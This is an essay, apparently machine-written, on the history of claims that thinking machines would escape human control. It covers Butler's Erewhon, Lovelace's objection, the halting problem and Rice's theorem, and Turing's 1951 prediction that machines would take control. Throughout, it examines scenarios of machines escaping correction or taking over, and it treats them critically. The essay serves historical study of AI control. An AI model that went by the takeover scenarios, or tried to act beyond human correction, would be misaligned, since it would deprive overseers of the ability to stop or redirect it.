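# Early claims that thinking machines would escape human control, from Butler to Good, and the later attempts to prove them

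## The claim, the view it opposed, and what an impossibility proof is

The claim is that people may one day build machines they can no longer control. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published it in 1863. The mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good took it up again between 1951 and 1965. All four argued in ordinary prose, but from 2016 on, a few computer scientists tried to prove that nobody can contain or control a sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

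"Loss of control" means here the state in which people can no longer stop, correct or redirect what machines do. The main texts, in order of date, are these:

- 1863 and 1872: Butler described machines as the coming successors of the human race, first in a newspaper letter, *Darwin among the Machines*, and then in his novel *Erewhon*.
- 1951: Turing, whose work of the 1930s founded the theory of computation, predicted that machines would at some stage take control.
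- 1960: Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned that machines could act too fast for their users to correct them.
- 1965: Good, a British statistician, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass every intellectual activity of any human and would design better machines in its turn.
- 2016 and 2021: Manuel Alfonseca and his co-authors argued from the theory of computation that nobody can contain a superintelligence, the later word for much the same thing as Good's machine.
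- From 2020: Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argued that advanced AI is uncontrollable.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline on the forum LessWrong, lists Butler, Turing and Good alongside novelists and playwrights such as Karel Čapek, in whose play *R.U.R.* (1921) robots kill all but one human. In its account, the ideas grew gradually over many decades as they passed from one person to another.

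### Three strengths of claim

The general worry covers three claims of different strength. The possibility claim is that machines could escape human control, because nothing in the nature of machines rules it out. The expectation claim is that people should expect machines to escape, given how machines improve and how people use them. The impossibility claim is that nobody can prevent it.

Turing made the expectation claim in 1951, when he wrote that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Good was less certain of the outcome in a 1959 passage that lukeprog also quotes. He thought that machines designing better machines might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. That advice would be pointless if he had thought prevention impossible.

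The expectation claim and the impossibility claim are independent. Someone who leaves a house unlocked in a bad district should expect a burglary, though a lock would prevent it. Conversely, no lock defeats every burglar, yet most houses are not robbed. This second case also shows that "nobody can prevent it" is ambiguous. It may mean that no method guarantees prevention, or that every attempt will fail. The first reading is much weaker, and mathematics is better placed to establish it.

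### Lovelace's objection

The usual reply to such worries is that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. The classic statement of this view is by Ada Lovelace, the English mathematician. In 1840 Charles Babbage lectured in Turin on his Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine of wheels and punched cards that he planned but never completed. Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, published an account of the lectures in French in 1842. Lovelace translated it and added long notes, and the combined text came out in October 1843.

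In the last of these notes she warned readers against "exaggerated ideas" of the Engine's powers. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate any thing" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her view, it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate a mathematical truth. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) named this view "Lady Lovelace's Objection", and the name is still used.

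Lovelace was writing about one machine, and danger was not her subject. Her remark becomes an argument about control only with a further step. If a machine does only what people order, then everything it does results from someone's order, and that person can give a different one. Each of the four early writers had to deal with this reassuring argument, whether or not he had her words in mind. Turing did so in 1950 by pointing to machines that learn, and Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, revived her view in 1960 to answer Wiener.

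The step is weak because a machine may do only what its instructions prescribe even though the people who wrote them don't know what it will do. Lovelace's other notes help to show this. She pointed out that nobody need have worked out a formula before the Engine could solve it, as long as people knew the series of operations. She also hoped the Engine would settle results that human calculators had not. Astronomers had computed about 295 coefficients describing disturbances in the Moon's motion, and their results agreed exactly on only 101 of them. A person can therefore know how to order a calculation without knowing its result. The orders can also be very short. In one of her examples, three operation cards used repeatedly replaced 330, and she thought the same three might replace millions in larger problems of the same type.

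### Programs and the halting problem

The theory of computation shows precisely how far anyone can close that gap by studying the instructions in advance, and the later proofs all build on that result.

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine follows step by step. Turing compared the computer to a human clerk who has as much paper as he needs and must follow a book of rules exactly. Most of the rules are routine, such as adding two stored numbers. The important ones send the machine back to an earlier instruction or make its next step depend on what it finds in its memory. Turing gave the example of a mother who pins up a notice in the hall telling her son Tommy to stop at the cobbler's each morning to see whether her shoes are done, and to destroy the notice once he has them. The same notice works for any number of mornings, and if the cobbler never finishes the shoes,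 Tommy will keep going back forever.

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, had already described a universal machine, which takes a description of any other machine and does what that machine would do. (The *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem", was the search for a mechanical test of whether a formula of logic is provable.) Modern computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory, which is why one computer can run many different programs. The design depends on writing a program as a string of symbols or a number, so that one program can be the input to another. This makes it natural to ask for a program that checks other programs.

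The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, on a given input, ever stops. The answer is often obvious, but sometimes finding it is as hard as solving an open problem in mathematics. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, make a related point with a program that takes a number and searches upwards from it for the next pair of twin primes, which are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The program stops on every input only if there are infinitely many twin primes, and Hamkins and Nenu list that as an open question. Running the program gives the answer for an input if it stops, but if it is still running after a year, it may yet stop the next day.

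Could a cleverer program do better, by analysing the text of other programs? A short argument, which Hamkins and Nenu give in its usual modern form, shows that none can do so in every case. Suppose that someone has written a program `halts` which takes any program and any input, always finishes, and always returns the right answer, yes or no. Anyone could then use it as a component in a second program, `q`:

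```
q(p):
    if halts(p, p) returns "yes":  loop forever
    if halts(p, p) returns "no":   stop
```

The input `p` is itself a program. `q` uses `halts` to check whether `p` would stop when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. Consider what happens when `q` is run on its own text. If `halts` returns "yes", `q` loops forever, so "yes" was wrong. If `halts` returns "no", `q` stops at once, so "no" was wrong. `halts` has to return one or the other, so a program that is always right cannot exist. Logicians therefore call the halting problem undecidable.

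Anyone who learns what a particular checker returned about `q` can immediately work out what `q` does. A second checker may well get it right, though someone can then build a new `q` that defeats the second checker. Every checker fails on some program, but they don't all fail on the same one. Turing noted in 1950 that a question one machine cannot answer may be easy for another.

Textbooks commonly, but not quite accurately, credit this theorem to Turing's 1936 paper. The machines in that paper run forever, printing the digits of a number, and the paper never uses the word "halt". One of the questions Turing proved undecidable was whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the halting result in a 1952 book, and the name "halting problem" appears in Martin Davis's 1958 book. Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, concludes that crediting Turing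 is incorrect. Hamkins and Nenu think a qualified credit is fair, since the printing and halting problems are equally hard and each translates easily into the other.

The translation is a simple case of a reduction, a proof that one problem is at least as hard as another because a solver for the first would also solve the second. One can rewrite any machine so that it stops when it would have printed the symbol, and runs forever if it would have stopped for any other reason. The new machine halts exactly when the old one prints, so a solver for the halting problem would also solve the printing problem. Lucas gives a construction of this sort, and Davis had one that reduces halting to printing. The printing problem is closer to the worry about control than the halting problem, since it concerns whether a machine will ever do one particular thing. The later papers reduce halting to the question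 of whether a program will ever do harm.

### Rice's theorem and the meaning of "undecidable"

The American logician Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in work published in 1953. Rice's theorem covers every property of what a program computes, meaning which output it gives for which input. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no single method can tell in every case whether a program has it.

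Suppose, for example, that someone has a perfect test for whether a program computes squares, so that it returns 9 for 3 and 16 for 4. Take any program `a` and any input `i`, and write a new program `t`:

```
t(n):
    run a on i
    return n × n
```

If `a` stops on `i`, then `t` reaches its second line and computes squares. If `a` never stops, `t` never returns anything. Applying the test to `t` would therefore show whether `a` stops on `i`, which no method can do in every case. So there is no perfect test for squaring programs, and the same argument rules out a perfect test for programs that compute a payroll. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which any text editor can check.

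A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every case of it correctly, though individual cases may still be solvable. Strachey (1965), in *An impossible program*, a letter to *The Computer Journal*, reported it as folklore among programmers that nobody can write a program that examines any other program and tells "in every case" whether it finishes. But a particular program on a particular input either finishes or doesn't, and people can often find out which. Engineers have built tools that automatically prove that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish. Programmers who need such assurance can write in a restricted language that makes the proof easy, or supply a proof along with the program.

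A checker may also return "don't know". A checker that approves only the programs it can prove harmless, and rejects the rest, conflicts with neither theorem. But it also rejects some harmless programs, perhaps a great many.

Limited memory also avoids the impossibility, but only in principle. A real computer has finitely many possible states, so a program that runs on it without outside input must either stop or return to an earlier state, and a checker could wait to see which. But the wait could be impractically long. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, calculated that a machine with a million two-state parts has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits.

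### What an impossibility proof needs

An impossibility proof shows by deduction that no method of a stated kind can do a stated task. A well-known proof in school geometry shows that no method using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts. The same tools can trisect a right angle, and adding two marks to the straightedge makes it possible to trisect any angle. Neither fact contradicts the proof, which covers only that task and those tools.

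An impossibility proof therefore needs a defined task, a defined class of methods, and stated assumptions. For the halting problem, the task is to determine correctly, in finite time, whether it halts, for every program and every input. The methods are all those that a computer could carry out. The assumptions include unlimited memory and the freedom to write any program, even one that contains a copy of the checker. The proof no longer applies if the checker may abstain or if some programs are forbidden.

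Human judgement may fall outside the class of methods that the theorem covers, but it is not safe to assume that a person could succeed where every program fails. In 1950 Turing considered a similar idea, the objection that undecidability proves machines inferior to minds. He replied that people had only asserted, without any sort of proof, that the human intellect is free of such limits.

The claim that nobody can control a superintelligence must be made more precise before anyone can prove it. Control might mean predicting what the system will do, keeping it from acting on the outside world, or switching it off, and a proof that its behavior cannot be predicted might not show that it cannot be switched off. The permitted methods might be limited to a program that inspects the system's code, or might also include human supervision and a decision not to build the system. An author must also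 specify whether the system may run any program or only programs from an approved set.

An impossibility proof also doesn't show how likely an outcome is. A programmer can't infer from the undecidability of the halting problem how often her own programs will hang. Anyone defending the expectation claim has to argue from facts about machines and the people who build and use them, as the early writers did, starting with Butler.

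## Samuel Butler on machines as our successors, 1863 to 1872

Butler was a clergyman's son who found, after Cambridge, that he could not in good conscience take holy orders. His father opposed his wish to study art, so in October 1859 he sailed for New Zealand to make money from sheep. By late 1860 he had a sheep run about 90 miles from Christchurch. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* came out at about the time he sailed. Butler read it soon after he arrived and was fascinated, although he later told Darwin that he knew nothing of natural history.

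Butler's first piece on the subject was a dialogue in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, on 20 December 1862. It is included in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a posthumous collection of his New Zealand journalism. One speaker explains natural selection with examples from the sheep country. The settlers' cats multiplied while there were quail to eat. When the food runs short, the weaker cats will starve and the stronger will breed, much as careful culling improves a flock. Small inherited differences add up in this way over millions of years. The speaker adds that anyone who rejects Darwin's conclusion must first show a limit to how far a species can vary. Darwin read the dialogue, praised it as a clear and accurate account of his theory, and sent it to an English editor in the faint hope of a reprint.

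Six months later Butler applied the same reasoning to machines in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to the editor signed "Cellarius" that *The Press* published on 13 June 1863.

### The argument of the 1863 letter

Butler begins the letter by claiming that machines had developed far faster than anything in the animal or vegetable kingdom. He traced them from the lever, which he treated as the ancestor of all machinery, to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. He proposed counting machines as a kingdom of their own. In his account, plants had developed out of minerals, animals had followed plants, and machines came next, though the world had so far seen only their most primitive forms.

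He then looked for signs of descent with modification, Darwin's idea that species come from common ancestors through small inherited changes. He saw the watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, smaller than its ancestors as some living vertebrates are smaller than theirs. If everyone took to watches, he thought, clocks would die out like the great extinct reptiles. He also thought some machines had rudimentary organs, the useless remains of parts that an ancestor needed. A friend who read the manuscript of *Darwin Among the Machines* asked for an example, and Butler's footnote gives the little knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe. On early pipes it was broad and flat, so that the hot bowl could rest on a table without marking it.

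Butler wrote that "subservience to the use of man" decides which machines last, as the struggle for life decides which variations last in nature. People kept and improved the machines that served them and dropped the rest. They were also giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he thought would one day be to machines what intellect had been to people. Steam engines of the time already had governors, which controlled their speed automatically.

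From all this he drew his answer to the often-debated question of what sort of creature would succeed humans as ruler of the earth. He wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". In the course of ages people would become the inferior race, weaker than the machines and also morally worse, since machines feel no greed, jealousy or guilt. People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Cellarius expected this life to be comfortable, because the machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones, and so would treat people kindly, as a sensible farmer treats his stock.

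At the end of the letter, Butler turned from the distant future to 1863. Every day, he wrote, more men were "bound down as slaves" to tend machines, and more were devoting their whole lives to improving them. The machines' final supremacy was only a question of time. He called for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he argued, the objection would prove that "the mischief is already done" and that people were already enslaved and accepted it.

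This is a very confident form of the expectation claim, and it involves an unusual kind of loss of control. People lose the power to stop machines because they have come to depend on them through a long series of improvements that they wanted. No machine in the letter resists or outwits its owners.

### "The Book of the Machines"

Butler rewrote and enlarged the letter twice, first as "The Mechanical Creation" for *The Reasoner*, a London paper, in July 1865, and then for his satirical novel *Erewhon*, published at the end of March 1872. He recalled in the *Preface to the Revised Edition* of 1901 that the novel's first edition sold out in about three weeks. The narrator reaches a remote country whose people destroyed their advanced machines long ago, and he gets into trouble for carrying a watch. Three chapters give his translation of the treatise that persuaded them to destroy the machines.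 A character in the novel wrote the treatise, so its opinions need not be Butler's.

In the first of these chapters, *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise writer asks whether machines could become conscious. He argues that someone who saw the earth when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust would have said that consciousness could never arise there, and would have been wrong. Another new form of mind might arise in the same way. He says that machines have little consciousness now, but that a mollusc doesn't have much either.

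He then argues that no sharp line divides living things from mechanisms. A hen's eggshell is a device for holding an egg, just as an egg-cup is. Some plants close on a fly but not on a raindrop. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots along the floor and up the wall to the window. He answers the objection that the potato's behaviour is merely chemical and mechanical by asking whether every human sensation isn't the same. He concludes that either much apparently mechanical action already contains some consciousness, in which case the higher machines may have the germs of it, or conscious humans descend from things that had none. In the second case, conscious machines may descend from the machines of his day.

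The argument supports only the claim that conscious machines are possible. The treatise writer says that there is "no *a priori* improbability" in them, meaning that nobody can rule them out in advance. To argue that they should be expected, he relies on the speed of machines' development, as Cellarius did. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years, and he points to the strides that machines have made in the last thousand. He fears the "extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are changing, rather than any existing machine, and he wants to destroy the most advanced ones, harmless as they are, while people still can. He does not expect human moral influence to keep machines in order, because he thinks it will never be safe to put much trust in "the moral sense of any machine", whereas Cellarius had expected machines to be morally better than people.

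The treatise writer answers the objection that machines don't breed by arguing that other machines have made nearly every machine, and that a system for producing new machines is a reproductive system. People have to help, but red clover also needs the bumblebee to reproduce, and nobody says it has no reproductive system. A machine need not copy itself either. Taylor and Dorin, in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas of self-reproducing machines, point out that Butler was thinking of groups of different machines that reproduce collectively. Foundries, lathes and rolling mills, for example, can together build a steam engine, though a steam engine never builds another. Butler compared a complicated machine to "a city or society", and he used ant colonies, where only some members breed, as a parallel.

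A bee visits clover for food and spreads the clover in the process. In the same way, people build better machines for profit, and as a result machines multiply and improve. Animals progress because they struggle with each other. Machines cannot struggle, so people do it for them, and anyone who neglects to adopt better machines falls behind his competitors. The treatise writer sees "no limits" to what such improvements may add up to. The 1862 dialogue makes the same argument, and it has the same weakness in both places, since not knowing of a limit does not show that there is none.

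This process favours machines that serve people so well that people cannot give them up. In *The Machines*, the last of the three chapters, the treatise writer argues that steam had allowed the population to grow. Withdrawing it suddenly would be like doubling the population without any more food, and would cause a general breakdown. He also expects nobody to notice when turning back becomes too harmful. In his account the complacent themselves predict that human bondage will come "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches", without any clash between people and machines, because most people will accept whatever gives them better food and cheaper clothes. The complacent also repeat, nearly word for word, what Cellarius, Butler's narrator in 1863, had said about kind treatment under the machines. In 1872 the treatise writer attributes this view to his opponents and says that he has nothing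 in common with them.

Butler's best illustration is an engine driver. A steam engine has to run once its steam is up. The driver has a working brake within reach, but he almost never stops the train for reasons of his own. He stops where others have told him to, or when something blocks the line. He obeys his employers because they provide him with food and warmth, which the engine also needs, in the form of coal.

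The treatise writer uses the driver to answer a version of Lovelace's objection. He argues that a man's actions follow from his constitution and the forces acting on him as regularly as a machine's do, so regular behaviour is no sign that machines are essentially different from people. This is a reasonable point about free will, but it does not show that the railway is out of control, because someone drew up the timetable and can change it. Butler saw this gap, and has the treatise writer ask whether the people who "drive the driver" act spontaneously. The narrator then omits the answer, saying it was obscure.

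The treatise ends with a demand to stop all mechanical progress and destroy every improvement of the previous three hundred years. The Erewhonians bargain over the figure and settle on 271 years. Cellarius had gone further and demanded that every machine be destroyed.

### Machines as limbs

Butler also argued against Cellarius in "Lucubratio Ebria", Latin for something like "a drunken night's work", which he sent from London after his return to England. *The Press* published it on 29 July 1865. He presented its argument as the sort of idea that comes with a late glass of whisky, but told the friend who received the manuscript that he had written it while drinking tea, according to a letter in *The Germs of Erewhon and of Life and Habit*, a chapter of his *Note-Books*.

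In this article Butler argued that machines are extra human limbs, and that it is a mistake to treat them as living creatures and expect them to triumph over mankind. Human progress began, he wrote, when some ape learned to carry a stick, which helped it to walk upright and later served as a weapon and a lever. Since then people have added other limbs that they can pick up and put down. An umbrella is an organ for keeping dry, a pocket-book holds part of its owner's memory, and a train is a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people can own at once. A human being is a "vertebrate machinate mammal", a backboned animal with machines for some of its parts, and so can change with every invention, while other animals change only as fast as their bodies do.

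In *Erewhon*, a second writer makes this case in the only serious reply to the treatise. He sees one danger, that machines might make people so equal in power that the physically weak would survive and pass on their weakness, until the human body had shrunk to a useless remnant and a person was only "soul and mechanism". Taylor and Dorin note that the scientist J. D. Bernal took up this worry about bodily decline in 1929.

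If machines are limbs, the rich have more limbs than the poor, and in 1865 Butler jokingly called the Rothschilds, the banking family, the most astonishing organisms the world had ever seen. The joke has a serious implication for control, because a machine that obeys its owner perfectly still adds to the owner's power, and most people own few machines.

Both theories accept that machines have made people what they are and that civilised life would be impossible without them. In 1865 Butler called people "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship", and the treatise writer agrees. The theories differ over whether a machine is separate from the person who uses it. A man would be in great difficulty without his legs, but nobody calls him their slave, because they go where he means to go. Whether a machine is a limb or a master should therefore depend on whether it keeps doing what its users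 want, and their dependence on it does not settle that by itself.

### How seriously Butler meant it

Some reviewers of *Erewhon* thought the machine chapters mocked Darwin by showing that his reasoning led to absurd conclusions, such as watches ruling the earth. In the preface to the second edition, Butler denied any such intention and professed the "most profound admiration" for Darwin's theory. He said he had expected readers to miss the point but had preferred not to spoil the chapters by explaining it. He was surprised that no reviewer had thought of the book that seemed the most natural target for such an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", but he did not name it. The most likely candidate is *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Bishop Joseph Butler, no relation, who defended Christianity by arguing from likenesses between religion and nature.

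If the hint is sincere, Butler offered the argument as an example of bad reasoning, in which a long enough string of likenesses makes an absurd conclusion look plausible. The end of the treatise fits this reading. Its author says he shrinks "with as much horror" from the idea that any race could supersede his own as from the idea that his remote ancestors were not human. He has relied on evolution throughout, so he can hardly object to non-human ancestors, and a reader who has accepted Darwin and kept his self-respect will wonder why non-human successors should horrify him. The author gives no other reason for the ban at this point.

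Taylor and Dorin report that scholars disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin or criticise him. They quote the novelist E. M. Forster, who admired Butler for mixing the actual with the impossible until readers could not tell them apart. They assume that the treatise represents Butler's own thinking because he developed it from his earlier articles. That assumption is doubtful, since the earlier articles contradict one another. Butler also liked to argue against himself under assumed names. In February 1863, writing as "A. M." in *The Press*, he criticised his own dialogue on Darwin, telling readers that its author was "deficient in scientific caution".

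Butler's later remarks favour the limb theory. In the preface of 1901 he wrote that his second article, on limbs, had led him to the theory in *Life and Habit*, which he still thought sound. He never vouched for Cellarius's argument in that way. He probably did not believe that machines would succeed humans, but he kept returning to the subject for nine years, and every version describes people's dependence on machines, whichever side he was arguing.

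### Who does the selecting

Butler's argument may be better than he thought, so it should be tested on its merits. Evolution by natural selection requires individuals that differ, descendants that inherit the differences, and conditions in which some kinds leave more descendants than others. Machines meet these requirements only loosely. Engineers vary their designs, new models copy old ones, and some models sell better. But no machine of Butler's time competed for survival through its own actions, since a watch, for example, does nothing to attract buyers or avoid being scrapped.

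Butler knew that people did the selecting among machines. In the footnote about his pipe, he explained that rudimentary organs are rarer in machines than in animals because human selection works faster than natural selection. In 1910 *Century Path*, the newsletter of an American Theosophist group, used the same fact as an objection, arguing that comparisons between evolution and technology fail because technology needs conscious human selection. It was criticizing an article by the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who had argued that both organisms and machines evolve towards a more efficient use of energy.

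Butler could have seen on his own sheep farm that selection by people tends to keep animals under human control. Farmers have bred sheep for thousands of years, choosing those that give good wool and meat and are easy to handle. Selection by people should also favour machines that do what people want, since a machine that doesn't stop when its owner needs it to is a bad product. Butler's comparison of how fast machines and animals improve also loses much of its force. Machines improved faster because people were improving them, so the difference reflects human inventiveness.

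The sheep also show what is wrong with the argument from dependence. Cellarius took the growing number of men who tended machines as a sign of slavery. Butler, by his own account, had "worked like a common servant" on his sheep run, yet the sheep were not his masters. Cellarius remarked that a great many people would die if all the animals in Britain disappeared, so people depend on their livestock even though they rule it. Butler was the master because he decided when to shear, sell and slaughter. Machines would have to take over decisions of that sort before anyone could say they held what Cellarius called "the real supremacy over the world".

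Part of the argument survives this criticism. A flock has one owner, who can decide what he wants for the whole of it, but nobody owns or chooses a country's machinery as a whole. Each manufacturer buys the most profitable engine, partly because his rivals will buy it if he doesn't. Together the manufacturers may create a situation that none of them chose and none can leave without heavy losses. This requires only competition between people and heavy losses from going back, both of which Butler described, and no ambition or intelligence in the machines.

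But the resulting loss of control is partial. People in this position cannot stop using machinery altogether, but they can still correct a dangerous machine or replace one kind of machine with another. Railways eventually gave up steam almost everywhere by changing to diesel and electric engines. Cellarius ignored this difference when he argued that people who cannot destroy all their machines must already be slaves, an argument that would equally make people the slaves of agriculture.

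Butler's stronger conclusion required machines that could maintain and reproduce themselves, so that human choices would no longer decide which of them lasted. He acknowledged this in 1863, writing that machines would depend on people for the continuance of their species until the "reproductive organs of the machines" developed. He thought these organs might develop, because people had an interest in bringing that about, but only in the very remote future.

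### Other Victorian visions

Other nineteenth-century writers imagined such machines, and Taylor and Dorin collect the main cases. Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, had already found something awful in the sight of "machines making machines" in his novel *Coningsby* (1844), but he had no theory of evolution to add. In 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray used boats to explain Darwin, and in his example too people do the selecting. If boats could breed, he wrote, people would keep the best sorts for each purpose, and the first boat would develop into many species.

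Alfred Marshall, later a leading economist, came closer than Butler to removing people from the evolution of machines. In about 1867 he read a paper called "Ye Machine" to a discussion club in Cambridge. He imagined a device with sensors, moving parts and many internal wheels. Whenever two wheels turned together, the machine would link them with a light band, and each repetition would tighten the band. The machine would thus learn by association, since the movement of one wheel would later tend to move the other. It might also build others like itself, with slight accidental variations. Those best at supplying themselves with fuel would last longest, and natural selection "would thus be in full operation". Marshall also supposed that a very powerful machine might discover unknown laws of nature and dig its own coal. Unlike Butler's machines, these compete on their own account. Marshall offered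 the paper as a thought experiment about how far a mechanism could account for mind, not as a warning.

The novelist George Eliot wrote a warning in "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of her last book (1879). Her narrator foresees machines capable of "self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction". They first put the less skilled out of work and then the most intellectual, until the human race dies out. The remaining machines do everything people did, but without any consciousness. Butler had spent many pages on whether machines could be conscious, but in Eliot's account the answer makes no difference to the danger. Butler believed she had taken the idea from *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin think she could have reached it independently, since she knew Darwin and had read the *Origin* within days of its publication, though they also consider it possible that she was alluding to Butler.

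The American writer Wilford Hall took the opposing view in 1891. He seems to have accepted that a machine might reproduce itself, but he argued that no inventor expects a machine to produce inventions more complex than itself. According to Taylor and Dorin, the mathematician John von Neumann showed about fifty years later that Hall was mistaken, by working out how a machine could make something more complex than itself.

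Marshall's paper had no influence on this debate, because it was not published until 1994. *Erewhon* stayed in print, and Turing referred to it in his 1951 prediction. Wiener also cited Butler.

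## Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would take control

By 1951 Turing had spent six years working on real computers. The National Physical Laboratory in London recruited him in 1945 to design one. In February 1947 he gave a talk that Jack Copeland, who edited the collection of Turing's papers *The Essential Turing* (2004), calls the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. In 1948 Turing moved to the University of Manchester as deputy director of its Computing Machine Laboratory.

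Turing's prediction that machines would take control comes at the end of *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a radio talk from about 1951 in which he questioned the common saying "You cannot make a machine to think for you". He gave the talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC programme made in Manchester in which a panel debated a guest's talk. The regular panellists included the mathematician Max Newman, who had brought Turing to Manchester; the philosopher Michael Polanyi; and Peter Hilton, a younger mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Turing died in 1954, and the journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed the text in 1996.

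### Gödel's theorem and the use of mistakes

Turing admitted that the machines people knew in 1951 seemed to support the saying, since most of them did one job quickly and without variety. But he thought a mathematical logician could not rely on that evidence. Logicians knew that a machine could in principle check any proof in *Principia Mathematica*, the formal system of Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, and find out whether a given formula was provable or disprovable. If the formula was neither, the machine would work forever without a result. Turing thought this was not very different from the behaviour of mathematicians, who had by then worked for hundreds of years on Fermat's last theorem without settling it.

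He then raised a subtler difficulty. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel had proved that any sufficiently powerful logical system, if consistent, contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing concluded that however people build such a machine, there will be cases where it fails to give an answer "but a mathematician would be able to". He conceded more here than in his 1950 paper, where he had replied that nobody had proved the human mind free of such limits.

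In the lecture, Turing said that people could trust whatever the machine did unless it broke down, whereas a mathematician makes a certain proportion of mistakes. He believed that mathematicians could not avoid these mistakes if they were sometimes to find an entirely new method. He therefore proposed building machines that would also make mistakes and would occasionally say something new and interesting.

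Turing used Gödel's theorem only to mark a limit on what a machine can answer. He did not argue from it that people would be unable to predict or stop a machine. The limit also offers little reassurance to anyone who fears machines, because a machine that cannot settle some statements of logic could still outdo people at trade, war or persuasion.

### A machine that goes to school

Turing thought that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any fixed range of tests, but that this would prove little. Such a machine would give itself away by repeating the same sort of mistake, unable to correct itself "or to be corrected by argument from outside". In his account, then, people can correct an intelligent machine, and being able to correct a machine is part of controlling it.

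Turing's remedy was to start with a fairly simple machine and educate it. The obvious way to cheat would be to arrange its lessons so that they automatically built a structure designed beforehand, which he thought almost as bad as hiding a man inside. To prevent this, he divided the work between two people. A schoolmaster would teach the machine without knowing in any detail how it worked. The mechanic who had built it would keep it running but not teach it. If the mechanic suspected a fault, he could return the machine to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there. Turing said the division would serve only to test the mechanic's honesty, so nobody would bother with it in the early experiments. The machine would have a typewriter but no hands or feet, and would spend most of its time on games such as chess and Go.

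The machine would keep a chronological record of every statement made to it or by it and every move in its games. It would also have what Turing called "indexes of experiences", such as an alphabetical list of words with the times they had occurred, or a list of patterns on a Go board. To choose a move, it would look up the features of the present position, find what it had done in similar positions, and check whether the result had been good or bad. If the precedents disagreed, it could at first follow the majority. Much later in its education, it would probably have worked out a more sophisticated rule for itself. By then its memory might also include its own past internal states, so that it would begin to remember what its thoughts had been.

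All this requires some way of telling a good result from a bad one. Turing suggested giving the schoolmaster two keys to press, one for pleasure and the other for pain. Over time the machine would come to treat other things as desirable or undesirable because they had regularly gone with pleasure or pain. An angry remark from the schoolmaster might then be enough, without any need to "apply the cane".

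Finally, each machine would have a tape of random digits, 0s and 1s in equal numbers, which would influence its choices, so two machines with the same schooling would develop differently. An experimenter could also steer a machine's development by faking some of the digits. Turing gave the example of fixing the choice at ten particular places. An untouched machine has a 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of making the same ten choices, so at least about one machine in 1,024 should turn out as well as the one the experimenter had helped. He warned that the figure could not be exact, since "degree of development" is a matter of judgement.

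People have a lot of power over this machine. The schoolmaster works the keys, the experimenter can fix its random choices, and the mechanic can undo any part of its education. But some of this power weakens as the machine learns, because it acquires its own rules for weighing evidence and its own signs of good and bad. Only the mechanic's power to restore an earlier state stays as strong as it was at first, and Turing did not mention that power again.

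### From more intelligent to in control

In the last paragraph of the lecture Turing assumed "for the sake of argument" that such machines were possible, and asked what would follow from building them. The reasoning takes only a few sentences:

1. People can build machines that learn from experience.
2. Machines do not die.
3. Machines can converse with each other and so sharpen their wits.
4. Once machine thinking has started, it will probably not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers".
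5. At some stage, therefore, people should expect the machines to take control, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

Turing had argued for the first premise throughout the lecture. He did not explain why the second and third matter, but his 1948 report to the National Physical Laboratory suggests reasons. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023), a study of Turing's humour, quotes the report's remarks that a person's education may take twenty years or more and that an isolated man develops no intellectual power. A human expert's training is largely lost when he dies, while a machine with a complete record never has to start again. Machines that could talk to each other would also have the contact with others that Turing thought a mind needs to develop.

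Most of the support for the fourth premise comes from points that Turing had made in 1950. He thought that the parts of a computer comparable to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He expected people to improve machines faster than evolution improves animals, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can look for a change that will fix it. He also thought that machines would soon help to write their own programs. Finally, he compared minds to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. In a pile below the critical size, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but above that size the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He suggested that most human minds are below the critical size, since an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few minds produce a whole theory, and he asked whether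 a machine could do the same. He admitted that this was not a convincing argument. Fast components do not guarantee fast learning either, so these points show at most that the fourth premise is probably true.

Even if all four premises are true, they establish only how intelligent the machines would be. Turing's conclusion that machines would take control also requires that a much more intelligent party will end up controlling a less intelligent one, which he never stated. This is not obvious, because generals, ministers and company owners often direct people cleverer than themselves, and the machine in the lecture can only type. The best evidence for this assumption is the position of human beings among the animals, which Turing linked in 1950 to the feeling that "Man" is superior to the rest of creation. But humans also have hands, and they did not depend on other animals to build them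 or supply them with power, as machines depend on humans.

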